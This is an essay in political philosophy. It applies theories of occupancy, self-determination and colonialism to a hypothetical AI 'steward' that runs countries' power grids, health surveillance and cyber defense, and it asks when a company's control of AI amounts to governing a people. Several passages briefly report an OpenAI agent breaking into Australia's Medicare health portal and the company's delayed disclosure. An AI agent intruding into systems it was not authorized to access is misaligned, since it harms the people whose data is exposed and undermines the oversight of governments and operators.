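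In her view, an Indigenous people's claim to land depends on whether its practices still rely on the place. Having been there first does not by itself strengthen the claim. She thinks the Taos Pueblo may have a continuing claim to Blue Lake, while the Cherokee, who now have flourishing lives in Oklahoma, have no special claim to return to Georgia. Landless farmers in Latin America may need land as urgently as an Indigenous people does, or more urgently, but other land might serve them equally well.

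The Cherokee example relies heavily on a philosopher's judgment about which practices are essential to a people, and the people concerned might judge differently. Stilz and Jurkevics (2021) debate a related problem in *Crises in Territorial Sovereignty*. Stilz wants to keep a world of self-governing territories while limiting states' rights to exclude people and control resources. The political theorist Anna Jurkevics doubts that such reforms can succeed, because she thinks territorial sovereignty itself causes the neocolonial and environmental crises they are meant to address. She also questions whether Stilz has engaged enough with Indigenous views of land.

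### Is a people a nation or a club?

Miller thinks Stilz's definition of a people is unstable and will force her to become either a nationalist or a voluntarist. Maguire (2022), in *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, explains the two positions. Nationalists hold that nations, as groups with a shared culture, have a special claim to govern themselves. Voluntarists of the kind closest to Stilz hold that any territorially concentrated group able to run a state may have such a claim, whatever its members have in common.

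Miller begins with Kant, who thought that people who can't avoid living side by side must accept a common legal authority and may compel one another to do so. This duty doesn't determine the boundaries between authorities. Stilz adds that the authority needs its subjects' actual support. Miller argues that this would let any geographically concentrated group secede once it stops supporting its state, and the world could split into ever smaller states.

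Stilz could avoid this by requiring that the group have something in common, but Miller thinks the common element will turn out to be nationality. She suggested that Scots and Quebecers have distinctive political priorities. Miller answers that Scottish political values differ very little from those in much of England, especially the North. He thinks the Irish claim before 1922 rested on a widely shared Irish and anti-British identity, which having seats at Westminster did nothing to remove.

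Miller reports that Stilz answers the charge of voluntarism by saying that people have a duty to submit to some reasonably just authority, but not necessarily to their current one. He replies that this abandons Kant. It does, but that should trouble only people who want to remain Kantians. The fragmentation of states is a more serious worry, though her conditions reduce it. A discontented region needs a long history of alienation and working institutions of its own, and even then it will usually get autonomy within existing borders. The label of voluntarism still fits. Maguire, a nationalist, discusses Stilz under the heading of collectivist voluntarism, and Stilz says that any persistently alienated minority can have a claim "no matter what unites them".

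The charge of nationalism is weaker. National feeling may well explain why the Irish couldn't affirm British rule, but on Stilz's account their claim came from that inability, whatever its cause. A minority that couldn't affirm its government because of religious differences or long neglect would have an equally good claim. Miller also argues that people who share a national identity tend to trust one another more, and that democracies need trust. If he is right, national groups may find self-government easier, but it doesn't follow that other groups have no right to attempt it.

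### People who don't stay put

Another objection, from Alejandra Mancilla's *Occupancy rights* (2020), is that Stilz's definition of occupancy mainly protects settlers and peoples with predictable patterns of movement. People whose lives consist of moving without a fixed pattern also have plans, which may matter as much to their autonomy as a farm does to a farmer's. Mancilla calls their interest "dynamic" occupancy and worries that the collective rights of settled peoples could override it. She also thinks that protecting such movement would help people form the political loyalties they need to solve humanity's common problems.

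Stilz can answer part of this objection. She gives the Sioux, who hunted wild buffalo, as an example of people with located life plans, so the relevant place can be a whole hunting range. And because occupancy is only a right of use, settled people can't turn travelers away whenever they like. But neither point does much to help someone with no regular range, who could spend her life crossing other people's territories without gaining a say in how any of them is governed. Mancilla would widen the definition of occupancy to protect her. If the wider definition also gave her a vote, though, a majority of people passing through could outvote residents who have to live with the result.

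### Neighbors nobody chose

In *Unwanted Compatriots*, Blake argues that Stilz is inconsistent about when people may refuse to share a state with others. Stilz accepts that if Scots are unwilling to share a state with the English, this can support a claim to govern themselves. But if the English are unwilling to share a state with immigrants, Stilz doesn't treat this as an equally good reason to keep the immigrants out, even though in both cases people are in a political community with others they didn't want.

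In *Reply to My Critics*, Stilz (2021) answers that immigrants, unlike an annexing state, rarely threaten to impose alien rule. An annexing state replaces or overwhelms a people's institutions, whereas an immigrant normally joins them and gets one vote if she becomes a citizen. An exception could be a movement of settlers large and organized enough to take over a small territory's government.

The case is harder if immigrants arrive lawfully, one by one, and over fifty years change a country so much that some of its older residents no longer support its institutions. If those residents are concentrated in one region and meet Stilz's other conditions, it seems she must let them claim autonomy to be consistent. But they couldn't use it to expel the immigrants, who by then would have occupancy rights of their own. Her reply to Blake therefore works best if alienation gives people a claim to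 govern themselves but no general claim to choose their neighbors.

A steward looks more like the annexing state than the immigrant. In the simplified case, it can change the system's rules by itself, while an immigrant asks for only one vote among millions.

### What this means for A, B and C

Stilz was not writing about AI, so applying her account to the three peoples is inference throughout. First, the steward can't add up support across borders. Only people who live in A count toward A's affirmation of the arrangement, which excludes the people of B and the steward's employees, investors and satisfied customers elsewhere.

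Occupancy rights belong to individuals, so B's unelected government can't sign them away to the steward in an electricity contract. If the contract lets the steward clear a valley for a reservoir, the families living there still have a complaint, even if everyone else in B supports the contract. The government also can't strengthen its claim to speak for B by driving out people who oppose the contract.

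C needs more care because the case description leaves open how its members feel about A. Suppose first that they have been alienated from A for decades. They have a council and live together in one region. If the steward objected that they lack the capacity for self-government because they couldn't run a power grid or track diseases without its AI, the same objection would disqualify A and B, which couldn't replace the AI either.

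C would then have a claim to self-government that A's approval couldn't satisfy. Stilz says central governments should not be free to withdraw a minority's self-government. It would be odd if A could hand it to a company, since A would be giving away a power it has no right to take. If recognizing C's claim would start a civil war, A may delay doing so, but A still lacks C's agreement in the meantime.

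Now suppose that C's members support their council and willingly take part in A's politics too, as many people in federal countries do. A's legislature can then speak for them on matters they leave to it, perhaps including cyber defense, but not on matters that belong to the council, such as the region's clinics. The steward has to find out who decides what within A before it can know whose agreement it needs. If C is an Indigenous people, the UN declaration's standard of free, prior and informed consent is a further reason to ask C directly.

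The steward might try to avoid all this by consulting its users. Suppose it holds an online vote among 40 million of them in ninety countries. They wouldn't be a people on Stilz's account, because they live scattered among neighbors who don't use the system, have no common institutions, and have no way to maintain a system of law together. Most of them have never intended to do anything with the others. The vote would also exclude many of the people who matter most, such as a farmer in A who has never opened the steward's app but whose milking machines run on the grid it controls.

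Users may still have a claim to a say, as customers or as individuals. Stilz requires a territory mainly because neighbors can't live under separate property laws, but a software company can often give different users different rules. Her reason for denying scattered socialists a government of their own is therefore a poor reason for denying users influence over a service. However, users' votes can't replace the agreement of A, B or C.

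Torsten Menge (2025) takes the point about distant dependence further in *How Far Does Occupancy Extend*. He argues that people's life plans now rely on global supply chains, so if occupancy protects life plans, people have occupancy interests in places far from home. By that reasoning, a patient in B whose hospital depends on servers abroad has an occupancy interest in the place where those servers are. It seems better to say that she has a claim to fair and reliable treatment by whoever controls the servers, since she doesn't live near them and couldn't be evicted from there. Still, Menge's argument shows that Stilz can't treat each territory as if its residents' lives depended only on what happens inside it.

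### What occupancy adds when a steward holds no land

A steward could run a country's power grid without owning any of its land. If occupancy rights only protected people from eviction, they would add little to the objection that nobody authorized the steward. But the AI system has to run on servers, which need land, electricity and often water for cooling, and people may live nearby.

Jurkevics (2021), in *Land Grabbing and the Perplexities of Territorial Sovereignty*, offers a way to tell when a land deal has become something more than a purchase. She studies the large-scale private purchase of land, much of it for farming, and 43 percent of the area that buyers target is inhabited. She argues that a sale hands over part of a people's power to rule when any one of four things is true:

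- The contract overrides domestic law or stops the state from regulating the buyer.
- Neither the buyer nor the state consults the inhabitants or includes them in the contract.
- The buyer gains unilateral control of resources and infrastructure.
- The buyer starts to act like a state, for example by running its own police.

A contract for a sugarcane project in Mali, for instance, provides that its terms override any later law. Other contracts require the state to compensate the investor for new environmental rules, which poor governments often can't afford to do. Jurkevics notes that a domestic buyer can meet these conditions as easily as a foreign one.

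The same questions apply to data centers, though they take up much less land than plantations. Suppose a steward builds one in a dry part of B, and the contract guarantees it water for thirty years whatever laws B passes later. In a drought, herders downstream can no longer water their animals. No one has moved them or taken their property, but the steward has undermined a practice their lives depend on. The herders can demand terms that leave enough water for herding to continue, but not all the water, because occupancy doesn't make them owners of the river. If the steward also built the region's only power plant and decided who got electricity in a shortage, it would control infrastructure in the way Jurkevics describes. Residents would have no such complaint about a data center that obeyed local zoning and water law like any other business, if they had a say in whether it was built.

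AI could also undo a way of life without using any land near it. Heyward, writing about climate change, argues that people can lose a place without leaving it, because a place consists partly of the physical features and shared meanings that make certain lives possible there. Inuit hunters still live in the Arctic, but thinning ice makes it harder for them to land whales, and the animals they hunt on land have become fewer and changed their migration routes. Heyward proposes a right against "nonspatial removal" in addition to the right of occupancy.

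Suppose the steward's AI makes industrial trawlers so efficient that people who fish from small boats in one coastal town can't earn a living. The residents keep their houses, but within three years the harbor market has closed and most of the young people have left. By Heyward's reasoning, the residents may have lost their place, just as the Inuit are losing theirs. Heyward thinks the many causes of climate change make it hard to say who has breached the right, but the steward would be easier to hold responsible.

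This argument needs limits, because new technology has always closed workshops and emptied some towns. Heyward refers to "swift or severe" changes, and Stilz's idea of autonomy includes revising plans as well as keeping them. A translator who loses her job to AI but has her town, her friends and other work to choose from may deserve help, but she has a weak case that anyone has taken her place away. The fishing town has a stronger case, because many of its residents' plans depended on the same harbor.

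In other cases occupancy explains little. After the OpenAI agent broke into Australia's health portal in June 2026, Australians could complain that a foreign company's system had broken into an institution they run, but the intrusion didn't drive people from their homes or make any town unlivable. Occupancy explains why the complaint belongs to the people who live in Australia and not to OpenAI's customers worldwide. It doesn't explain what was wrong with the intrusion, or how much control a company would need over such an institution before it was governing the people who rely on it.

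## When does control of advanced AI amount to governing a people?

Stilz objects to empire because it is rule by outsiders. Her objection does not apply to a company that merely sells a popular product, so anyone who wants to use it against a steward must first show that the steward rules. This is hard to show because a company has no monarch or parliament and usually calls the people who rely on it customers.

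People who complain about "powerful" technology companies often confuse influence, dependence and governing. A company has influence when it changes what people think or want but leaves the decision to them, as a newspaper does. People depend on a company when they would suffer if it stopped supplying them. It governs them when it makes binding decisions for them. Suppose a country buys all its gas through one foreign pipeline. The country depends on the pipeline's owner, but the owner doesn't govern it as long as the country's own officials decide which homes and factories go without gas in a shortage. If the owner makes that decision, it has begun to govern, even if it decides sensibly.

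The remedies differ too. A long contract and full storage tanks would satisfy a country that worried only about dependence, but not people who object to a foreign company deciding whose heating goes off.

A company can have enormous influence over a people without governing them. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, divide corporate power into three kinds. Companies use instrumental power when they lobby politicians, structural power when their market position lets them set the agenda, and discursive power when they shape what people want or consider normal. A company could have all three and still leave every binding decision to legislators. Structural power comes closest to governing, because a company in a strong enough position can dictate terms that nobody can refuse.

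### Four tests for governing

Scholars have no agreed test of when a company starts to govern. The four conditions below are an inference from several strands of their debate. A steward governs a people in some matter when:

1. it sets rules that individuals can't avoid by declining to deal with it;
2. it enforces those rules;
3. the rules settle something the people would otherwise decide in common;
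4. the people has no workable way to end the arrangement.

A rule that people can avoid, such as a gym's dress code, is closer to an offer than to government. The rules of an electricity grid are harder to avoid because they reach every home connected to it. Software can even bind people who have never used it. Huw Roberts (2024), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of police forces that buy AI systems to predict who will commit crimes. The people these systems profile never accepted any terms.

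Those who do click "I agree" may have had no real choice either. Linnet Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, applies to technology companies a distinction the philosopher Jean Hampton drew about states. People give convention consent when they cooperate because they see no reasonable alternative, and endorsement consent when they think the authority is justified. A patient who accepts a company's terms because the only clinic in town uses its software has given convention consent. Taylor argues that where people can't opt out, we may need to hold companies to the standards we set for public bodies. But a company could owe the public such standards, including openness and fair treatment, without governing anyone.

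A rule differs from advice because it is enforced. States have police and prisons, while Taylor and Roberts both point out that technology companies can't conscript anyone. A company usually enforces its rules by withdrawing its service. Losing a film subscription is a nuisance, but a family that could lose its heating in January will probably obey.

Software can also make disobedience impossible, so the company doesn't need to threaten anyone. In 2020 Apple and Google released an interface that let contact-tracing apps work across both companies' phones but prevented health authorities from building a central database of infections. Roberts recounts that Britain and Germany accepted these terms after struggling to develop effective apps of their own. The companies' choice may have protected privacy better than the governments would have, but it meant that two American companies decided how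 much a British or German health ministry could learn from its own app.

Subject matter counts because many private bodies make and enforce rules. A casino strictly enforces the rules of blackjack, and its customers may have no other casino within a day's drive, but nobody thinks the legislature should have written those rules. On Stilz's account, people have an interest in making the institutions they share, and a company that decides who gets electricity in a shortage interferes with that interest in a way a casino does not. Taylor lists activities for which she would demand more of companies: sorting citizens so that someone can act on whole populations, affecting rights such as free speech on a large scale, and making information policy on subjects like public health.

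Peoples differ about which matters to decide collectively. One may run its own railways while another leaves them to business. The fairest way to judge whether a matter is one for collective decision is probably to look at the people's own practice. A new technology that no legislature has considered has no such practice yet, so the best guide may be how the people handles the closest older equivalent.

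The fourth condition concerns whether the people as a whole can exit. A city that hires a bus company and can replace it next year is still in charge of its buses, even if the company draws up every timetable. France had this kind of exit in 2020, when it turned down the Apple and Google model for contact tracing and built an independent app. Taylor borrows a question that the British politician Tony Benn recommended asking powerful people: "how can we get rid of you?"

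People can have no answer to Benn's question without living under a new government. In Taylor's main example, South Africa hired Cash Paymaster Services to distribute welfare payments electronically, and it became the only company able to do so. It used the data it collected to market other products to the recipients, and deducted payments straight from their welfare accounts. Even after a court case proved corruption, the company kept its contract because the grants had to go out. South Africa had no workable exit, and the recipients had a serious grievance. But the company fails the third test because it paid out grants that the state had decided to give, and did not take over welfare policy.

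A steward may govern even if it has never used its power to change the rules. A parliament governs fishing even in years when it passes no law about fish, because it leaves the old rules in force. This reasoning doesn't imply that a general who could stage a coup already rules the country. The general would first have to seize control of the courts and ministries, whereas the steward's system already applies the steward's rules every hour.

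### Are technology companies already sovereigns?

Roberts distinguishes control of a technology from authority over it, which he defines as legitimate control. He finds that the largest technology companies have a great deal of control over AI. But the public has little input into their decisions, and it is doubtful whether their products do enough good to make up for that. He therefore calls them "quasi-sovereigns", where "quasi" refers to their lack of legitimacy rather than to their having only part of a sovereign's power.

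However, he is writing about control over a technology. A drug company has this kind of control over its pills, since it decides what goes into them and can correct defects, but it doesn't govern the patients who take them. His evidence that companies control AI therefore doesn't settle whether they govern people, which depends on what rules the companies make and for whom.

Roberts also counts good results as a possible, though contested, source of legitimacy. This is hard to reconcile with Stilz's view, since a reformed empire could claim legitimacy on the same grounds. But Roberts warns against treating customers' enthusiasm as proof of legitimacy. Some Uber users opposed regulation because they wanted cheap rides, but platforms have often kept prices low until their rivals gave up and then changed the terms.

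In *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, Chinmayi Arun (2024) argues that competition drives AI companies across borders in search of new markets, cheap labor and permissive laws. For example, a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label abusive and disturbing text. An instrumentalist could endorse this complaint about exploitation without mentioning self-determination. Imperialism in Arun's sense doesn't require a company to rule. She also describes companies lobbying for favorable laws and steering regulators' priorities, which is closer to ruling but is still influence. However, a legislature that passed whatever a company drafted would be governing in name only.

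Srivastava and Bullock doubt that companies will replace states, and expect the two to cooperate and compete. They distinguish sovereignty as an institution from sovereignty as a practice. States guard the institution closely, so no technology company, however rich, can join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. In practice, private bodies do much of the work that people expect of sovereigns, such as fighting wars and delivering welfare. If this is right, the survival of states is weak evidence of who governs a particular matter. For example, a country could keep its UN seat while a company decided how the country's hospitals ration care.

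### A health service, a dangerous tool and a break-in

Babylon Health, a British startup that offered medical care through an AI symptom checker, claimed to cover more than 20 million people in 17 countries. In August 2023 it filed for bankruptcy in the United States, entered administration in Britain and began to close its service in Rwanda. This disrupted health care for about 2.8 million people, according to *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026), an opinion essay from the University of Cape Town. The essay argues that the company had been governing all along, through contracts that patients couldn't see, and that a state too weak to govern a company cedes governance to it.

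That conclusion goes too far. A state too weak to inspect restaurants leaves diners unprotected, but the restaurants don't become a government. Babylon comes closest to governing on the third test, because a program that steers patients toward or away from treatment helps determine how a country uses its scarce doctors. The other tests are harder to meet. Patients could presumably still go to an ordinary clinic, though perhaps a distant or crowded one, and the harm came from the company's departure, not from any order it gave. Rwanda's case looks like dependence on a supplier that failed. If Babylon had threatened to leave unless the government changed its health policy, it would have come much closer to governing.

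The strongest cyber capabilities of 2026 models are a better candidate. A model that finds weaknesses in a network can help its owner repair them or help a criminal break in, so developers restrict these capabilities and decide who can use them. Their decisions are important because weaknesses can be exploited quickly. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

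Suppose a developer refuses to let a hospital in B use its model to check the hospital's own network. The hospital can't avoid the decision, and the model enforces it by refusing to help. Governments commonly license explosives and control arms exports, so deciding who may hold a tool for breaking into networks resembles decisions that peoples already make collectively. The hospital has a partial exit, since it can hire human specialists or try another developer.

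A locksmith who refuses to teach a stranger to pick locks doesn't govern him if there are many locksmiths and a law about burglary tools. But if only a handful of companies have the skill and no law determines who may learn it, their refusals function as a public licensing system. The companies then govern one narrow matter, especially for foreign peoples, whose legislatures would find it hard to dictate the criteria. A developer may still be right to restrict access, since releasing an AI tool with that skill to everyone could be much worse.

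The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is the most alarming of the three cases but the least like governing, because an intruder can do great harm without setting rules for anyone. OpenAI's decision about when to tell the government is harder to classify. The agent reached non-public health statistics, and when OpenAI finally wrote to the government, it used a publicly available email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

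OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI could therefore decide when a government would learn about a breach of its own systems, because the law didn't address the matter. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents, and that a new regulator would test models and impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the bill in 2027. A company that a people can overrule within a year or so isn't governing them in the sense of the fourth test. However, a duty to report incidents does little good if a company keeps quiet and nobody else notices them.

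### If a state can overrule the company

The Australian response suggests a general objection. A state can tax companies, regulate them or ban their products. If it can overrule a company whenever it likes, surely the state governs.

A state's power to overrule a steward doesn't show that the steward isn't governing. A city council governs parking even though a national parliament could abolish the council. For self-determination, it matters who can overrule the steward. If the people's own institutions can, the steward acts with their permission, but if only a foreign government can, the people is subject to two outsiders. The United States could pass a law on how OpenAI must treat Kenyans, for example, and Kenyans would have had no part in making it.

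The European Union has the strongest claim to hold this power for its own population. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the market. Fines are easier to use than withdrawal orders because they don't interrupt anyone's service. If thousands of European hospitals relied on one model, an order to withdraw it would hurt their patients first. Srivastava and Bullock note that the EU works with American technology companies to build its "sovereign cloud" while regulating them.

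Few states have a market like the EU's. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* argues that AI companies may ignore a single state, but a bloc of states with common standards can compel them to comply. Arun adds that a company can respond to a ban by selling the same product in a more permissive country, much as manufacturers export pesticides that the United States doesn't allow at home. So a law that protects people in one country may increase the pressure on people in another.

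Governments often say they want "AI sovereignty", but they disagree about what it requires. García-Herrero and Dutta's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) contrasts two standards. Under the first, a state is sovereign over AI if it can build and own the technology, which only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can do. Under the second, a state is sovereign if it can shape how the technology behaves through rules, standards and market leverage, whoever built it. Most countries can't meet the first standard, since the United States and China control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-center capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. Self-determination doesn't require meeting it either, just as a people doesn't have to manufacture its own police cars to control its police.

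Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, offers a version of the second idea for states that can't build such systems. He asks whether a state can still switch providers, impose conditions on them, adapt the technology to its own needs and take part in making national and international rules. He acknowledges that regulation can't remove the advantages of the largest companies. He proposes that states buy computing power jointly, share research facilities and insist on common technical standards that let a customer change suppliers without rebuilding everything. He also notes that such standards help only if there is another supplier to change to.

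His questions help identify policies that give governments little real control. A government might announce a national AI system that is actually a foreign company's model running in a local data center. If the company controls the model's updates and can withdraw its license, the government has gained little more than the data center. Many African governments lack even formal control over updates and licenses. Two Stellenbosch University researchers report in the Daily Maverick that African institutions don't control the model updates, audits or terms of use of the systems they rely on. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after AI-invented references turned up in it. In another report, *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Belli recommends building capable institutions before adding more complicated rules.

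States outside Europe vary in how much power they have to resist AI companies. Australia has a far smaller market than the EU, but it refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from its copyright laws and told them to negotiate licenses with Australian rights holders. A state with courts, technical staff and a market that companies value can refuse much of what they want. A poor state that relies on one company for an essential service may have the same legal powers but be unable to use them without putting that service at risk. Under the fourth test, such a state has no workable exit, regardless of its constitutional powers.

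Belli's questions are about states, however. An unelected government could switch providers and impose conditions without asking its population. The people would then not be governing itself, even if the company wasn't governing it.

### Does the steward govern A, B and C?

The steward passes three of the tests easily. Hardly anyone in A, B or C can live outside its power grid. It can enforce its rules by cutting off supply, and none of the three peoples can replace its system. Whether it passes the remaining test depends on whether its rules cover matters the people would decide in common.

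Many of the steward's rules will be purely technical. The voltage in a power line, for example, is not a matter for a legislature. But the steward can also change the rules that decide whether a factory or a suburb loses power first. If its disease surveillance detects an outbreak and it tells the health ministry, it is advising. But if it chooses whose medical records to search, it is deciding how much privacy a people will give up for health. Its cyber defense could stop an attack on a hospital, or cut a country off from a foreign news site that the steward judged unsafe. Since the steward can change all these rules alone, it governs the three peoples in these matters. It doesn't govern their schools, their marriages or most of their criminal law, so calling it a world government would be an exaggeration.

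A has the best chance of taking these decisions back, because it is a large market and its legislature could fix the order of power cuts by law. If the steward had to obey, it would become something like the city's bus company on this point. But A can't do without the system, and the law would have little force if the steward could ignore it and wait for A to give way.

Whether the steward governs the people of B depends on the contract. If the contract lets B's government decide the order of power cuts, B's government governs on that matter and the steward carries out its decisions. If the contract covers only price and reliability and leaves the steward free to set the order, the steward governs the people of B with their rulers' permission.

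C has the least control, because its council has no dealings with the steward and any concession A wins goes to A's legislature. Even if A's legislature decided the order of power cuts, C's clinics would still have to wait for a list that C's council had no part in writing.

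## Does a just steward wrong peoples who never authorized it?

Suppose the steward does govern A, B and C when it decides whose power goes off first, whose medical records it searches and which foreign websites its cyber defense blocks. Suppose too that it makes all these decisions fairly. Stilz doesn't discuss stewards, but her account of colonial rule supports the following argument against this one:

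1. The steward governs the three peoples in some matters.
2. A body has the right to govern a people only if it protects the members' basic rights and most of them freely affirm its rule.
3. Most members of the three peoples do not affirm the steward's rule.
4. Each people has, or could build, just institutions that could decide these matters and that its members would affirm more willingly.
5. A body that has no right to govern a people wrongs it by refusing to hand such matters over, unless handing them over would cost too much.

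So a steward that refuses to hand these decisions over, when it could do so without an unreasonable burden, wrongs all three peoples however well it governs them. The argument has no premise about authorization. On Stilz's account, the wrong lies in the current relationship, and the lack of a vote or signature at the start matters only as evidence about that relationship.

### Testing the premises

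The steward controls the order of power cuts, so it is hard to deny that it governs. The requirement of affirmation is more controversial. Stilz takes it from Hegel, who thought freedom has an objective and a subjective side. People are objectively free when their institutions protect their rights. They are subjectively free when they experience upholding those institutions as an expression of themselves and not as something an alien power makes them do. A steward can't give people this experience by protecting their rights more thoroughly, just as British reforms didn't bring the Irish to affirm the union.

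The requirement, if accepted, supports only a modest claim. According to Stilz, a group has a very weighty claim to self-determination when its rulers violate its human rights, deny it representation and leave it persistently alienated. A group that is alienated but has fair treatment and the vote has a weaker claim, which can justify imposing "at least moderate costs" on other people. The three peoples fall in between, because the steward treats them justly but none of them has a vote on its rules.

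In the simplified case, A's legislature never voted and nobody asked C, but we aren't told whether the peoples affirm the steward's rule. A people can come to support a ruler it never chose, as Stilz thinks happened in Hawaii, or stop supporting one it did choose. Suppose A's voters approve the steward in an honest referendum in 2027, but by 2040 two-thirds of them are asking for the arrangement to end, in repeated votes with high turnout. A may owe the steward compensation for breaking the contract. But on Stilz's account the steward has lost its right to govern A, because that right depended on support that A's people no longer give.

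The reasons for a people's alienation affect the strength of its claim. Stilz compares a colonized people to the wife of a former alcoholic. Her husband is now sober, loving and sincerely sorry, but she may reasonably be unable to feel that the marriage is hers, because nobody can undo its history. Stilz calls this a warranted failure of affirmation. Other alienated peoples have no history of oppression and are more like a man who has always got on with his family but no longer shares its goals. Stilz thinks Scotland and Quebec may be like this. Their claims still matter, but others may reasonably ask them to bear more of the burden of leaving.

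A steward that won its position by selling a good product has probably given people no such history to resent, so its peaceful rise weakens the case against it but doesn't refute it. But if its agents had once broken into A's hospital records and the steward had kept quiet about it for months, A would be justified in distrusting it even after it reformed.

Handing a matter over can be easy, because a people can set a rule without running the system. If C's council instructed the steward that clinics must lose power last, the steward would only have to change some settings. The argument therefore gives C a good claim to write the instruction, but a poor one to the servers, which its 400,000 adults couldn't run.

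Handing over a decision can also put people in danger. If B's unelected government controlled the search of medical records, it might use them to find dissidents. Stilz gives basic rights priority in such conflicts, because people who live in fear can't freely affirm anything. But she thinks a colonizer shouldn't judge whether its own subjects are ready to govern themselves, and would leave that to an impartial international institution. By the same reasoning, the steward may have good grounds for refusing to hand the decision to B's government, but it shouldn't be the only judge of those grounds.

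### Could a people regard the steward's system as its own work?

Stilz argues that a state is its citizens' own work because it couldn't function without their willing contributions. This applies even to a conquered people, once they come to affirm their new state and help run it.

Stilz doesn't discuss automation, so this is an inference. A steward that doesn't need the goodwill of the peoples it governs may also leave them nothing to contribute, because its software reads the meters, balances the load and disconnects people who break the rules.

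A defender of the steward could answer that the system still depends on people. Technicians repair the lines, nurses act on the outbreak alerts, and the pylons stay up only because nobody cuts them down. But Stilz's account requires people to mean their actions as part of a joint project. A householder who pays her bill to keep the heating on doesn't mean it that way, and neither does someone who leaves a pylon alone.

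Suppose that after twenty years the people of A love the system and call it "ours", though nobody has frightened or deceived them. Their affection would be authentic, but their belief that they made the system would be false. Stilz asks citizens to affirm "their political cooperation together", and these citizens would have hardly any cooperation to affirm. Read strictly, her test would bar a fully automated steward from ever gaining a right to govern, however popular it became.

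That seems too strict, because people can also make something theirs by deciding what it does. In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Massimo Renzo (2019) describes two philosophical accounts of how a people acts as a group. On one, which he attributes to Stilz, the members share intentions. On the other, which follows Christian List and Philip Pettit, they need only a suitable procedure, such as voting, that combines their judgments into one decision. A village might install automatic gates on its irrigation canals and vote every spring on whose fields get water when. The schedule would be the villagers' work even though nobody opened the gates by hand. If an engineer abroad wrote the schedule, it wouldn't become the villagers' work just because they liked it. On the second account, a people could make an automated system its own by writing the rules, even if it did nothing to enforce them.

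Stilz has a reason to resist this, since she thinks one vote in a large electorate contributes too little to explain how citizens make their institutions. But if she is right, automation threatens self-government at home too. A's own government could automate its tax offices and police until it needed nothing from its citizens except their votes. Stilz also held in 2015 that a people comes into being only through cooperation in institutions. If so, a government that needed nobody's help could rule a population for a century without that population ever becoming a people.

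### Must a people help to write the terms?

Not all philosophers who think benign colonial rule is wrong explain the wrong by the subjects' failure to affirm that rule. Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* that colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. The terms can be unequal because one side imposes the association on the other, or because its institutions then give one side less say. A reformed empire could give everyone an equal say, but it would still have imposed the association.

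Ypi compares such an empire to parents who force their daughter into a marriage. The husband drinks and bullies her, so the parents end the marriage and force her into another, with a richer and kinder man. She had no more say in the second marriage than in the first. Ypi thinks a foreign ruler who replaces a bad local one still wrongs the people in the same way. She leaves open whether outsiders should sometimes replace a bad ruler anyway.

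Ypi doesn't think a people is free to refuse every offer. She holds that political groups that come into contact have a duty to work out fair terms with each other. If Lina refuses to talk to Susan, Lina may be acting wrongly, but Susan may not assault her to make her talk. By the same reasoning, a people that refuses to join a steward's fair scheme for detecting epidemics may wrong its neighbors. The neighbors may press it hard to change its mind, but on Ypi's account they may not enroll it by force.

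Signing a contract isn't enough to make its terms fair either. Ypi's example is the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. In the English text, the Maori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria. In the Maori text, they gave up "the government over their land" but kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what we now call sovereignty. B's contract could go wrong in a similar way if it lets the steward "adjust service parameters", and B's ministers think this means voltages while the steward thinks it includes the order of power cuts. Ypi also objects to bargains made by people who depended on goods the colonizers had introduced, such as guns and alcohol. B's first contract might escape that objection, but a renewal might not, because by then B's hospitals would depend on the steward's system.

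Ypi doesn't treat formal independence as the test of whether colonial injustice has ended. She thinks justice has not been restored in former African colonies over which France still has an economic and political hold, which critics call "Françafrique." But she thinks no colonial injustice is now occurring in Guadeloupe and Martinique, whose residents are French citizens with full rights and representatives in the French parliament. It follows that A could keep its flag, army and legislature and still have a colonial relationship with the steward.

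Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, disputes whether colonialism involves a procedural wrong beyond its familiar crimes. According to Renzo, one of her objections is that most French citizens never consented to the French state either, so Ypi's account can't separate colonial rule from ordinary government. Ypi answers that citizens of a state can change its laws on equal terms, whereas colonized people live under rules that reflect the colonizer's power. This answer works only for states whose citizens do have equal power. Ypi accepts this, and says that a state that imposes itself on some of its citizens and keeps them unequal wrongs them for the same reasons. This is a problem for A, whose legislature may be treating C that way.

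### Whose decisions are they?

Renzo thinks forced association can't be what distinguishes colonial rule, because annexation also forces people into a state. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, citing a referendum with an official 96.77 percent in favor, a result few outsiders trust. Renzo finds no commentator who calls this colonialism. His point matters for defining colonialism but less for judging a steward, because if the people of Crimea were wronged, the wrong is just as serious whether or not it counts as colonialism.

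Renzo's own account starts from the individual, who governs herself only if she can act and is the author of what she does. Someone in a coma fails the first condition, and someone under hypnosis fails the second, because the hypnotist has chosen what she does. Annexation is like the coma, because the annexed community no longer exists as a group that makes decisions. Colonial rule is like hypnosis. The community still has its own offices, taxes and laws, but some or all of its decisions express the colonizer's will.

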